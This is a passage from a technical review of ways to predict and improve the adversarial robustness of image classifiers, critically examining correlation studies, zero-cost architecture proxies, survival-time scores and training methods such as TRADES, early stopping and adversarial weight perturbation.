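The two targets conflict partly because a network with no robustness has no gap. Consider three imaginary networks:

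| Network | Training robust accuracy | Test robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Adversarial training, overfitted | 95% | 48% | 47 points |

The network with the smallest gap is useless under attack, and the one with the largest gap is nearly as robust as the best. In Kim and colleagues' pool, about a quarter of all pairs contain one ordinary and one adversarially trained network. Ordinary networks usually fail on nearly every attacked picture, so ranking by gap and ranking by robustness will put most of these pairs in opposite orders.

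Khachaturov and Mullins cite the study as evidence that boundary thickness, flatness and local Lipschitz estimates do not measure robustness comprehensively, and their abstract calls earlier measures inadequate proxies for robustness. The study's main-text results do not establish this, because they concern the gap. All three measures did better in the appendix, where they ordered between 66% and 71% of pairs correctly by test robust accuracy. That is still too low to rely on, so the criticism may be fair.

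Khachaturov and Mullins also use a different target, relative robust accuracy, and they claim that effective dimensionality is more effective than earlier measures. To support that claim, they would need to test it on the same networks and against the same target as those measures. They used Kim and colleagues' software for their adversarial training experiment, and the 1,344 trained networks are public, but they report no such comparison.

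Predicting robustness is also different from predicting ordinary generalization. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) examined how far training inputs lie from the decision boundary, using models from a contest on predicting generalization. Among models trained on the same dataset, this distance was not consistently related to performance on new data. The paper treats the distance as a sign of robustness but does not measure robust accuracy, so the evidence is indirect. Still, it suggests that a measure's success at predicting ordinary test error is a poor guide to how well it predicts robustness to attack.

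### What changes when the weakest networks are left out

Kim and colleagues repeated the gap analysis for networks whose average loss on attacked training pictures was at most 1.5. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so this removes networks with little or no robustness. Several results changed sharply:

| Measure | τ with gap, all networks | τ with gap, loss at most 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
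| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Average flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | 0.04 |

Boundary thickness went from no relation with robustness to a fairly strong one. It also predicted robustness well when the comparison included only networks with standard adversarial training, the kind its inventors had used. Their claim held for those networks but failed when Kim and colleagues added networks trained with TRADES and MART.

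The paper reports π with the training method fixed, but not τ with test robust accuracy for this smaller pool. Most of the relations still hold. Within a training method, the local Lipschitz estimate averages −0.45, average flatness −0.42 and boundary thickness 0.36, so these measures do more than separate ordinary networks from adversarially trained ones.

Another flatness measure, the amount of random noise a network's weights can take before its error on attacked images rises by ten points, is less reliable. Its τ with test robust accuracy was 0.61 across all networks, the joint highest in the study. Within a training method, τ averaged only 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.57 across the four methods. The high overall score is therefore weak evidence that the measure can identify the more robust of two networks trained by the same method.

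### Measures that already contain an attack

The four measures most strongly related to test robust accuracy (|τ| between 0.58 and 0.61) all use attacked training images. The attack was ten-step PGD, which was also used to compute test robust accuracy, so these correlations mainly show that networks that resist PGD on training images tend to resist it on test images too.

The margin's relation to the gap is partly built in, because the margin on attacked training pictures measures nearly the same thing as training robust accuracy, which is one of the two terms in the gap's formula. If every network had a test robust accuracy of 50% and only the training figure varied, the margin could predict the gap almost perfectly without giving any information about test robustness.

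These measures do not save computing time either. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so attacking the whole training set takes about five times as much computation as measuring robust accuracy directly on the test set. However, these measures leave the test images unused, which a developer with few labelled images might value.

Kim and colleagues' versions of boundary thickness, average flatness and the local Lipschitz estimate also use PGD. The best measure that uses no attack was 1/γ², where γ is the margin that 10% of the clean training pictures fall below. Its τ with test robust accuracy was 0.44, which means that the two put 72% of pairs of networks in the same order. A higher value went with more robustness, which suggests that robust networks had smaller margins on clean pictures. But squaring removes the sign, so margins of 0.1 and −0.1 both give a value of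 100, and the result is hard to interpret.

A rank correlation can also miss a relation that changes direction. The networks with high test robust accuracy had an average loss between about 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training pictures. Networks with a higher loss had not learned to resist the attack well enough, and many with a lower loss had overfitted. The τ between this loss and test robust accuracy was −0.58 across the whole pool, but for a network already at 0.5, a lower loss is more likely to go with lower robust accuracy than with higher.

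### Predicting the value as well as the order

Kim and colleagues also fitted linear formulas that predicted the size of the gap from the loss on attacked training pictures and one other measure. For networks with a loss of at most 1.5, R² was between 0.86 and 0.91 whichever measure they added. Adding parameter count gave 0.87, although parameter count alone has almost no relation to the gap. The loss on attacked pictures therefore accounted for nearly all of the formulas' predictive power.

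When the measures were used to predict test robust accuracy, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. The measure based on random weight noise and attacked images did best, followed by two other flatness measures at 0.41 and 0.40. The input-gradient norm, which had tied for the best result on the gap, reached only 0.09. The paper's main text describes flatness as a poor predictor of the gap and the input gradient as a reliable one, but the ranking is reversed for robust accuracy.

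However, R² does not show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Across all networks, the more robust ones tended to be flatter by the measure based on weight noise, but sharper by the measure with an R² of 0.41. So these results do not support a general rule that flatter networks are more robust.

Combining measures predicted the gap better than using one. In a five-fold test, which fits a formula on four fifths of the networks and tries it on the rest, the attack loss alone had an average τ of 0.72 with the gap, while a formula with four measures reached 0.82. The paper does not specify whether the split kept similar networks together. If it did not, two networks that differ only in batch size could fall on opposite sides, and the test would then show how well the formula works on networks very similar to those used to fit it.

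### A weak test of parameter count

The near-zero results for parameter count are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because the study has only three network sizes. A third of all pairs are therefore ties, and τ cannot exceed about 0.67. Among the other pairs, the larger network had the higher test robust accuracy about 51.5% of the time.

Those pairs also differ in training method, data and everything else. When only the architecture changed, ψ with test robust accuracy was 0.14, so the larger network had higher robust accuracy in about 57% of pairs. The largest of the three designs has only about four times as many parameters as the smallest. Kim and colleagues also did not vary training settings such as the λ of TRADES, which Wu and colleagues found should rise with width. The study shows that size is a poor guide to robustness among networks with very different training, but it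 provides little evidence about the effect of a hundredfold increase in size when training is tuned for each network.

### Networks from other laboratories

The check on RobustBench covers more than 100 published networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including vision transformers and networks trained on synthetic images. On all three datasets, the τ between the gap and both margins and the input-gradient norm was at least 0.25 in absolute value.

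Path norm's correlation again depended on how the networks were grouped. On CIFAR-100 its τ was 0.09 over all networks and averaged 0.55 among networks of the same architecture. Kim and colleagues could not examine the other settings in the same way, because they did not know, for example, which networks were trained with early stopping. This check also concerns the gap, so it does not show that the input-gradient norm predicts robust accuracy across datasets.

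### A 2026 study of architecture and pretraining

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026, *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*) found the same sensitivity to grouping in a much more varied set of models. Using only the weights, they tried to predict the robustness of 116 models for text, images, audio, proteins and other data. Their statistics summarize the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions.

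They studied robustness to shifted data, with no attacker. For image models, they trained a simple classifier on top of the frozen network using ordinary ImageNet pictures, then recorded how much accuracy fell on pictures with heavy random noise. The noise was not chosen to fool a particular model, so the results cannot show whether a statistic predicts robust accuracy under attack. The results are relevant here because of what happened when the models were pooled.

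The researchers divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and pretraining, which in some cases also meant by type of data. The table gives the average size of the rank correlation between the chosen statistic and the loss of accuracy:

| Grouping | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All 116 models together | 0.245 |
| By pretraining method | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 0.745 |
| By both | 0.824 |
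| By both, with parameter count as the only measure | 0.686 |

No single statistic predicted robustness with the same sign in every group of models. The average stable rank, for example, is a soft count of the directions that a weight matrix stretches strongly. Its correlation with loss of accuracy was 0.81 among BERT-style models trained on English text, but −0.89 among models of the same general type trained on proteins.

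The rise from 0.245 to 0.824 overstates the benefit of grouping, because Bae and colleagues picked the best statistic for each group using the same results they were trying to predict. Each group has between 5 and 16 models. With seven unrelated statistics and five models, the chance that at least one correlation would reach 0.8 in either direction is about 63%. The researchers used theory to narrow the choice of statistics, but they based the final selection on the results. They also left out four models because they broke the pattern in their groups. Parameter count matched or beat the chosen statistic in six of the 15 groups.

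They did make predictions for three new model families before testing them, and the direction was right each time. This is better evidence, but two of the families had only two models each, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right for each. The third family had 11 models for brain recordings and a correlation of 0.82. Those 11 exclude LUNA-base, which went against the prediction.

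### A procedure for testing a new measure

These results suggest a procedure that would make claims about a new measure easier to trust.

1. Name the target before computing anything, including the norm and budget, and state whether a high value of the measure should be good or bad. For choosing a model, the target should be robust accuracy on test pictures. The gap suits questions about overfitting, and only among networks that are robust on their training data.

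2. Hold out whole families. Use some architectures and training methods to settle the measure's formula, sign and constants, such as the z in effective dimensionality. Then test it on architectures and methods that played no part in those choices. Keep every model in the results, including those that break the pattern, unless a rule written in advance excludes them.

3. Compare the measure with clean accuracy and parameter count, which take almost no work to obtain. Fit a prediction from those two, add the new measure, and see whether predictions for the held-out families improve. If the measure uses an attack, compare it as well with robust accuracy under a short attack that takes the same computing time.

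4. Attack the networks strongly. Run AutoAttack on all of them, and add an attack adapted to the defence wherever there are signs of gradient masking. If this takes too long, it is better to test fewer networks than to rely on a weak attack. Use enough pictures to tell the networks apart. With 1,000 pictures and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* discards comparisons in which the difference could be noise, and of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only 328 remained.

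5. Report the spread. Give τ for each family separately, with the number of networks and a scatter plot, and draw attention to the worst result. With ten networks and no real relation, τ still has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a value of 0.4 means little. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* trains ten networks at each setting and looks for the pair of settings where a measure does worst. Every measure ordered all the comparisons wrongly for at least one pair, but some were reliable across most of the others, and the paper reports that too.

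6. Check the measure's stability. *Position* recommends auditing measures for fragility, for example by retraining with slightly different settings. Rescaling the class scores or the layers without changing any answer is an even quicker test because it needs no retraining. A measure that passes may still be useless, since a number that never changes is perfectly stable, so this check has to come on top of the test against robust accuracy.

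## Choosing between models with one number

A measure can order most pairs of models correctly and still rank the wrong model first. For example, if five models are numbered from 1 (most robust) to 5 (least robust) and a measure ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, only two of the ten pairs are in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ is 0.6. But anyone who chooses the top-ranked model gets the third most robust one.

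In a larger pool, ranking the wrong model first hardly affects τ. If a measure puts the worst of 100 models first and orders the other 99 perfectly, τ is still 0.96.

### Regret

The figure that matters when choosing a model is regret, which is the robust accuracy of the best available model minus that of the chosen one. If the five models have robust accuracies of 55%, 54%, 50%, 45% and 40%, choosing model 3 gives a regret of 5 points. If the top three instead have 55%, 54.9% and 54.8%, the same choice gives a regret of 0.2 points, although τ is 0.6 in both cases. A measure that ranks the models 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 has a τ of −0.2 but zero regret, because it puts the best model first.

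Calculating regret requires attacking every candidate model. Researchers can therefore use regret to test a measure on models they have already attacked, but a developer who has attacked every candidate no longer needs the measure.

A developer with a handful of trained models should attack them all. Based on Kim and colleagues' time estimate, AutoAttack takes about 39 hours per network on one graphics card, so five networks would take about eight days and several hundred would take more than a year. With several hundred, a fast measure is useful for reducing the pool to a size that the developer has time to attack.

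### Scoring architectures before training

Neural architecture search automatically looks for a good network design. To find a robust one, it would ideally train every candidate adversarially and then attack it, but this takes far too long, so researchers use shortcuts. The survey *HERCULES* (2026) describes several. RobNet trains candidates adversarially for only a few passes over the data before attacking them, REASON computes the candidates' CLEVER scores, and RACL penalizes an estimate of the Lipschitz constant during the search.

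Zero-cost proxies are numbers computed from an untrained network with random starting weights, usually with one forward and one backward pass on a small batch of pictures. Researchers designed most of them to predict clean accuracy. They often test them on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 small designs with recorded accuracies. Each design has six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, such as a convolution or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. *ZAPS* (2026) reports rank correlations from −0.27 to 0.78 between 13 proxies and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

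Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested whether such proxies also predict robust accuracy. They fitted a random forest to 80% of the 6,466 distinct designs in the collection to predict robust accuracy from the proxies. The table gives R² on the other 20%, with robust accuracy measured under PGD at a budget of 1/255. ImageNet16-120 is a reduced version of ImageNet.

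| Dataset | Clean, most important proxy | PGD, most important proxy | Clean, all proxies | PGD, all proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | −0.31 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average accuracy for every network. On both CIFAR datasets, a single proxy that predicted clean accuracy well was almost useless for predicting robust accuracy. All the proxies together did much better, but the forest learned from about 5,170 networks that other researchers had already trained and attacked, and a developer with a new kind of design has no such collection. The networks also had ordinary training, so the results may not apply to designs meant for adversarial training.

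### A zero-cost proxy for robustness

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, a paper at the ICLR conference, designed a proxy specifically for robustness. In simplified notation, it is

$$R = -\,e^{tK}\cdot C,\qquad K=\frac{1}{MN^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_{m,i}\cdot g_{m,j},\qquad C=\frac{\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2}{h}$$

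The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights and take N = 25 pictures. For each picture i and each of M = 11 layers, compute g, the gradient of the network's output with respect to 50 sampled parameters in that layer.
2. Take the dot product of the gradients for every pair of pictures, and average over all pairs and layers. The result, K, is large when changing the parameters shifts the output in a similar way for all the pictures.
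3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the pixels, move the input a distance h = 50 along the direction z given by the gradient's signs, and compute the gradient again. The size of the change, divided by h, is C. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes.
4. Combine K and C, with t = 5,000,000 to balance them. R is always negative, and a value closer to zero should mean a more robust design.

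The theory behind the proxy concerns the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of dot products between the gradients for every pair of pictures. In an infinitely wide network, this matrix stays the same during training, and its smallest eigenvalue λ limits how slowly the error can shrink. Feng and colleagues apply the same limit to adversarial examples:

$$\text{adversarial error after training}\ \le\ e^{-\hat\lambda t}\cdot \text{adversarial error before training}$$

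Here λ̂ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel for adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues replace both factors on the right-hand side to avoid generating adversarial examples.

"Measuring Neural Network Robustness with a Single Number" replaces the starting adversarial error with the curvature C. An earlier result links curvature to the loss an attacker can cause, provided the gradient with respect to the pixels points along the most curved direction. Another study measured this alignment on CIFAR-10, where 1 is perfect, and found 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. The proxy uses untrained networks, so the 0.90, measured after training, offers little support for it.

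*Measuring Neural Network Robustness with a Single Number* also replaces −λ̂ with +λ, where λ is the eigenvalue for clean pictures, because a larger λ went with higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy in its experiments. An appendix offers a proof, but it only writes λ̂ as −λ plus a remainder, which is possible for any two numbers. With a very small perturbation budget, adversarial examples are almost the same as clean pictures, so λ̂ and λ should be nearly equal and the new sign would be wrong.

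Finally, K is the average entry of the kernel rather than its smallest eigenvalue, and the two can move in opposite directions. For two pictures with gradients of length 1, the average entry is 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0 if the gradients are identical, but they are 0.5 and 1 if the gradients are at right angles. With these replacements, R no longer bounds the adversarial loss, so the case for using R depends on experiments.

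### How well the proxy ranks and picks

Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS search space, in which a network is a stack of small cells and the search chooses the operations inside them. Across these networks, τ between the proxy and robust accuracy was 0.33, so the proxy ordered about two thirds of pairs correctly. For six earlier proxies, τ ranged from −0.14 to 0.23.

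A seventh, MGM, had a τ of −0.29. MGM is the same average as K, so ranking networks by low K alone would give a τ of about 0.29. Adding the curvature C therefore raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from about 64.5% to 66.5%.

After adversarial training, the design chosen with the full proxy nevertheless had 52.00% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 49.07% for the design chosen with reversed MGM. This compares only one design from each version, so luck may explain part of the gap.

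τ and the quality of the pick can also change separately when the proxy's settings change. Changing h from 50 to 5 left τ at 0.33, but the robust accuracy of the top-ranked network fell from 42.93% to 41.90%. Changing t by a factor of 10,000 moved τ between 0.26 and 0.34 without changing the accuracy of the top-ranked network. Regret can't be calculated from the paper's tables because they don't give the robust accuracy of the best of the 223 networks.

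For the main search, Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random DARTS designs and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. Scoring took 0.017 GPU days, or about 24 minutes on one graphics card. RACL had taken 0.5 GPU days, and a more traditional search, which trains one large network containing all the candidates, took 8.5. Only the search is faster, since every method still has to train its chosen design adversarially.

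The advantage in robustness is much less well established than the advantage in speed. The chosen design had 49.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.59% for RACL, the next best of the searched designs, but this result came from a single search. In a separate test with two searches, average accuracy under 20-step PGD was 51.98%, lower than the 52.75% in the main result. An older proxy designed for clean accuracy averaged 51.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points.

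*NERO-Net* (2026) also points out that adversarial training makes it hard to tell how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness. This matters for explaining why a design works, but less to a developer who will use adversarial training anyway and wants the best combined result.

### Tests beyond the original search space

In a search space of designs similar to WideResNet, the network selected with the proxy had 53.89% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.43% for one from an earlier robust search. On NAS-Bench-201, τ was 0.38 under very weak attacks but fell to about zero under stronger APGD and Square attacks. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to ordinary training, which leaves almost all of the networks with robust accuracy near zero. That explanation is reasonable, but it means NAS-Bench-201 cannot confirm that the proxy works at realistic attack budgets.

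The design found on CIFAR-10 did much worse when moved to Tiny-ImageNet-200, a dataset with 200 classes. After adversarial training there, it had the highest accuracy of the designs compared, both on clean images and under a one-step attack, but only 15.72% under 20-step PGD. DSRNA, a design from an earlier robust search, had 24.32%, so the regret was 8.6 points.

Feng and colleagues also report that the proxy systematically overrates networks without skip connections. Most of its 100 top-ranked designs had none, although such networks are often hard to train and less robust. The proxy is calculated only from starting weights, so it misses problems that appear during training. The design it selected on CIFAR-10 does have skip connections, so this error did not determine the result of that search.

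No other group appears to have tested the proxy. *HERCULES* mentions a newer benchmark of adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 networks, which would suit such a test well.

### Survival time and training cost

A different approach measures how long an attack takes to succeed. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, borrowed survival analysis from medicine and engineering, where it predicts how long patients live or parts last. Their model estimates S(t), the probability that a network has not yet failed after an attack of length t:

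$$S(t)=S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\phi}\right),\qquad \phi=\exp(\theta_1x_1+\dots+\theta_px_p)$$

S₀ is a baseline curve, the x values describe the network and the attack, and the θ values are fitted to the data. If φ is 2, the network lasts twice as long as the baseline. The area under the curve is the expected survival time, which gives the TRASH score:

$$\text{TRASH}=\frac{\text{training time per picture}}{\text{expected survival time}}$$

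Meyers and colleagues call a network broken if its score is above 1, which means that fooling it on one picture takes less time than training took per picture. They computed the score for ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under six attacks and several simple defences.

Deeper ResNets survived slightly longer, but mainly because each run of the network took longer. Depth itself added little, and ResNet-18 often scored better than ResNet-50 or ResNet-152. Every network did very badly against the one-step attack and PGD. Meyers and colleagues conclude that deeper ResNets offer little real robustness for their extra training time. Depth and running time rise together, though, and five network sizes may be too few to separate their effects. The experiments also left out adversarial training because it is slow, so the conclusion may not hold for ResNets trained to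 resist attacks.

A follow-up study shows more directly that survival time partly measures speed. In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) trained and attacked one kind of network on three types of graphics card. Running time affected survival about as strongly as the size of the attacker's change did. One card was associated with about 20% longer survival, but accuracy under attack was almost the same on all three. An attacker with a copy of the network can run it on a faster card, so a developer should not count this extra time as robustness.

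The TRASH score can also get worse when a defence works. Suppose seven-step adversarial training takes eight times as long as ordinary training and halves the attack's success rate, which roughly doubles the expected survival time. The score becomes four times worse, although the network now resists the attack on half the pictures. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) presents the score as a way to reject vulnerable architectures early. It can help a developer weigh training time against survival time, but it should not replace robust accuracy in the final choice.

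### Screening, attacking and deciding

A weak measure can still save a lot of work if it is used to draw up a shortlist. Suppose there are 1,000 untrained designs whose robust accuracies would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that a proxy has a τ of 0.33 with them and that its errors follow a bell curve too. The expected regret is then approximately:

| Strategy | Networks trained and attacked | Expected regret |
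|---|---|---|
| One design at random | 1 | 6.5 points |
| Best of ten random designs | 10 | 3.4 points |
| The proxy's first choice | 1 | 3.3 points |
| Best of the proxy's top ten | 10 | 1.1 points |

The proxy's first choice is about as good as the best of ten random designs, and attacking its top ten designs removes about two thirds of the remaining regret. *ZAPS* uses a similar procedure as a baseline for clean accuracy, ranking the designs with each proxy and then training the top ones.

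The developer should first screen models within one family, using a measure that has worked on similar models, because many measures fail when families are mixed. If there are several families, it is safer to take a few models from each than to rank them all together. Screening can miss good models that the measure consistently undervalues, and the shortlisted models can all share one flaw, such as missing skip connections. To check whether the measure is helping, the developer can add a few random models to the shortlist and see if they do worse than the others.

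The developer then attacks every model on the shortlist with AutoAttack at the same budget, after adversarially training any that are still untrained. The result can still overstate the robustness of a model with masked gradients. Chance can also determine which model scores highest. If ten models all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 1,000 pictures, the best result will average about 52.4%. Attacking the leading models again on new pictures gives a fairer estimate.

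The last step is to consider clean and robust accuracy together. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced the harmonic robustness score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, to measure the trade-off between them. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, Feng and colleagues' design has 53.92% clean and 15.72% robust accuracy, for a score of 24.3. DSRNA has 44.42% and 24.32%, for a score of 31.4.

DSRNA has the better score, but Feng and colleagues' design would give more correct answers overall unless attackers altered more than about 52% of the inputs. Both accuracies can leave out failures that the test doesn't cover, such as those caused by attacks with a different norm or by pictures unlike those in the test set.

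## Using a measure to guide adversarial training

A measure that ranks trained networks well by robustness may still fail as a training target. The evidence that it ranks well comes from networks that weren't trained to improve it. When a network is trained on the measure, the easiest parameter changes that improve the score may leave robustness unchanged. For instance, a network can shrink the input gradient of its cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident.

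The reverse can also happen. Suppose researchers add a penalty on some measure to two training recipes:

| Recipe | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | measure 10, robust accuracy 50% | measure 8, robust accuracy 52% |
| B | measure 5, robust accuracy 45% | measure 3, robust accuracy 47% |

The penalty adds two points of robust accuracy to each recipe. But the network with the lower measure is more robust in only two of the six pairs, because recipe A is better for reasons unrelated to the measure.

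### Penalizing changed predictions with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its clean error is 12.70% and its boundary error is 40.26%.

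Both errors are counts of pictures, so they have no useful gradient for training to follow. Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth quantities and prove, for two classes, that these give an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the best possible clean error. Their extension to more classes is a heuristic. In its usual form, the loss for a picture x with label y is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

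where CE is the cross-entropy loss, f gives the predicted probabilities, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The attack inside this loss looks for the change that most alters the predictions. It starts from a tiny random change, because the divergence is zero at the clean picture and so is its gradient. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled pictures.

The penalty would be useless as the only target, since a network that gives every picture the same answer reduces it to zero. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points on a line whose label switches every ε. A classifier that is always right on clean points has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can move any point into the next strip. A constant classifier has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. The weight λ determines how far training moves from the first kind of classifier towards the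 second. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they found:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising λ from 1 to 3 increased robust accuracy by five points and reduced clean accuracy by about three. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only one more point and reduced clean accuracy by about another two.

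With a larger network and λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD. Its boundary error was 12 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and its clean error was 2.4 points higher. The penalty reduced the boundary error as intended, but this comparison makes TRADES look better than it is, because the two networks also differed in when training stopped.

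### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how much the stopping point matters. They ran ordinary adversarial training and attacked the network on test pictures after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the size of the training steps. It then fell to 48.6%, even though the adversarial loss on the training pictures kept improving. The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

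| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is early stopping. The developer holds some labelled pictures out of training, attacks the network on them at regular intervals, and keeps the version with the highest robust accuracy. The developer uses this direct measure of robustness only to choose among saved versions of one network. Training doesn't optimize the held-out figure, so it is unlikely to improve unless the network becomes more robust.

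Early stopping accounts for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%, and plain adversarial training matched it when stopped at its own peak. A comparison under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) supports this. With the best version of each network, robust accuracy was 52.60% for plain adversarial training and 53.08% for TRADES. Both papers chose the best versions using test images, which makes the figures slightly too high for every method. Using a separate validation set avoids this.

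Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, two kinds of data augmentation, smoother training schedules and networks of other sizes. None of these did significantly better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled images sometimes did, although the results varied widely from epoch to epoch. Early stopping matters less with far more data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the best CIFAR-10 network appeared before epoch 90 of 400 when training used only the original images, but at the end of training when 20 million generated images were added.

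### Seeking flat minima with adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the pictures. If ρ(w) is the adversarial loss with weights w, AWP solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{v}\ \rho(w+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{ in every layer } l$$

The inner value equals ρ(w) plus its worst-case sharpness, so AWP works on both at once. For each batch, it takes four steps:

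1. Attack the pictures with ten steps of PGD.
2. Shift the weights one step in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked pictures. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have length 20 may move by at most 0.1.
3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

This adds about 8% to the training time. The table shows the accuracy of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. Pre-training starts from a network trained on other data, and RST adds unlabelled images to the training set.

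| Training method | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP | Clean | Clean with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 86.07% | 85.57% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 84.65% | 85.36% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 84.17% | 84.43% |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% | 87.89% | 88.33% |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% | 89.69% | 88.25% |

AWP improved robust accuracy in all five cases, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and raised clean accuracy in three of them. This is good evidence for AWP as a training method, since each comparison changes only one part of the recipe and uses a strong attack.

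Much of the effect of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is to prevent robust overfitting. For a smaller network, AWP raised accuracy under PGD at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. When the best checkpoints with and without AWP are compared, the gain was only 2.6 points, from 52.79% to 55.39%.

A flatter loss does not always make a network more robust on test images. Among the five training methods the paper compared, plain training with early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest robust generalization gap, but not the highest test robustness. It stopped at about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, 20 points below what full training reached. Raising γ to 0.02 made the AWP network's loss even flatter, but lowered its robust accuracy on both training and test images.

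Random weight changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to make the loss as flat as AWP did with γ = 0.005. Changes that large made the network hard to train, and its robust accuracy fell. Two networks can thus be about equally flat but differ in robustness because one fits the training data much better. This helps explain why flatness ranks finished models poorly. In Kim and colleagues' pool, the worst-case sharpness measure closest to the one AWP reduces ranked only about 61% of model pairs correctly by robust accuracy. AWP works when it lowers sharpness without making the network fit the training data much worse.

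### Penalizing slope and curvature

A simpler idea is to penalize the slope of the loss with respect to the picture:

$$L(x)+c\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|$$

*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) proposes a penalty of this kind, which needs no adversarial examples. It is appealing because it isn't tied to one attack. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an earlier input-gradient penalty, the network had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD. An ordinary network in the same paper had 95.29% clean accuracy, so the penalty may have been too weak to change much. The result rules out that version of the penalty, but a heavier one might do better.

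Even a heavy penalty on the slope controls the loss only very close to the picture. If the loss curves upwards, it can be flat at the picture and steep a short distance away. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) therefore penalizes the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the picture:

$$L(x)+c\sum_i\lambda_i^2$$

Adversarial training makes the loss less curved around each picture. The paper examines whether this low curvature makes the network robust or is a side effect of something else. The penalty lowers curvature without adversarial training, so any robustness gained this way would be evidence that curvature itself matters. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) combines both ideas. For each wrong class, it penalizes a slope, and it also searches for the direction of greatest curvature and penalizes the curvature along it.

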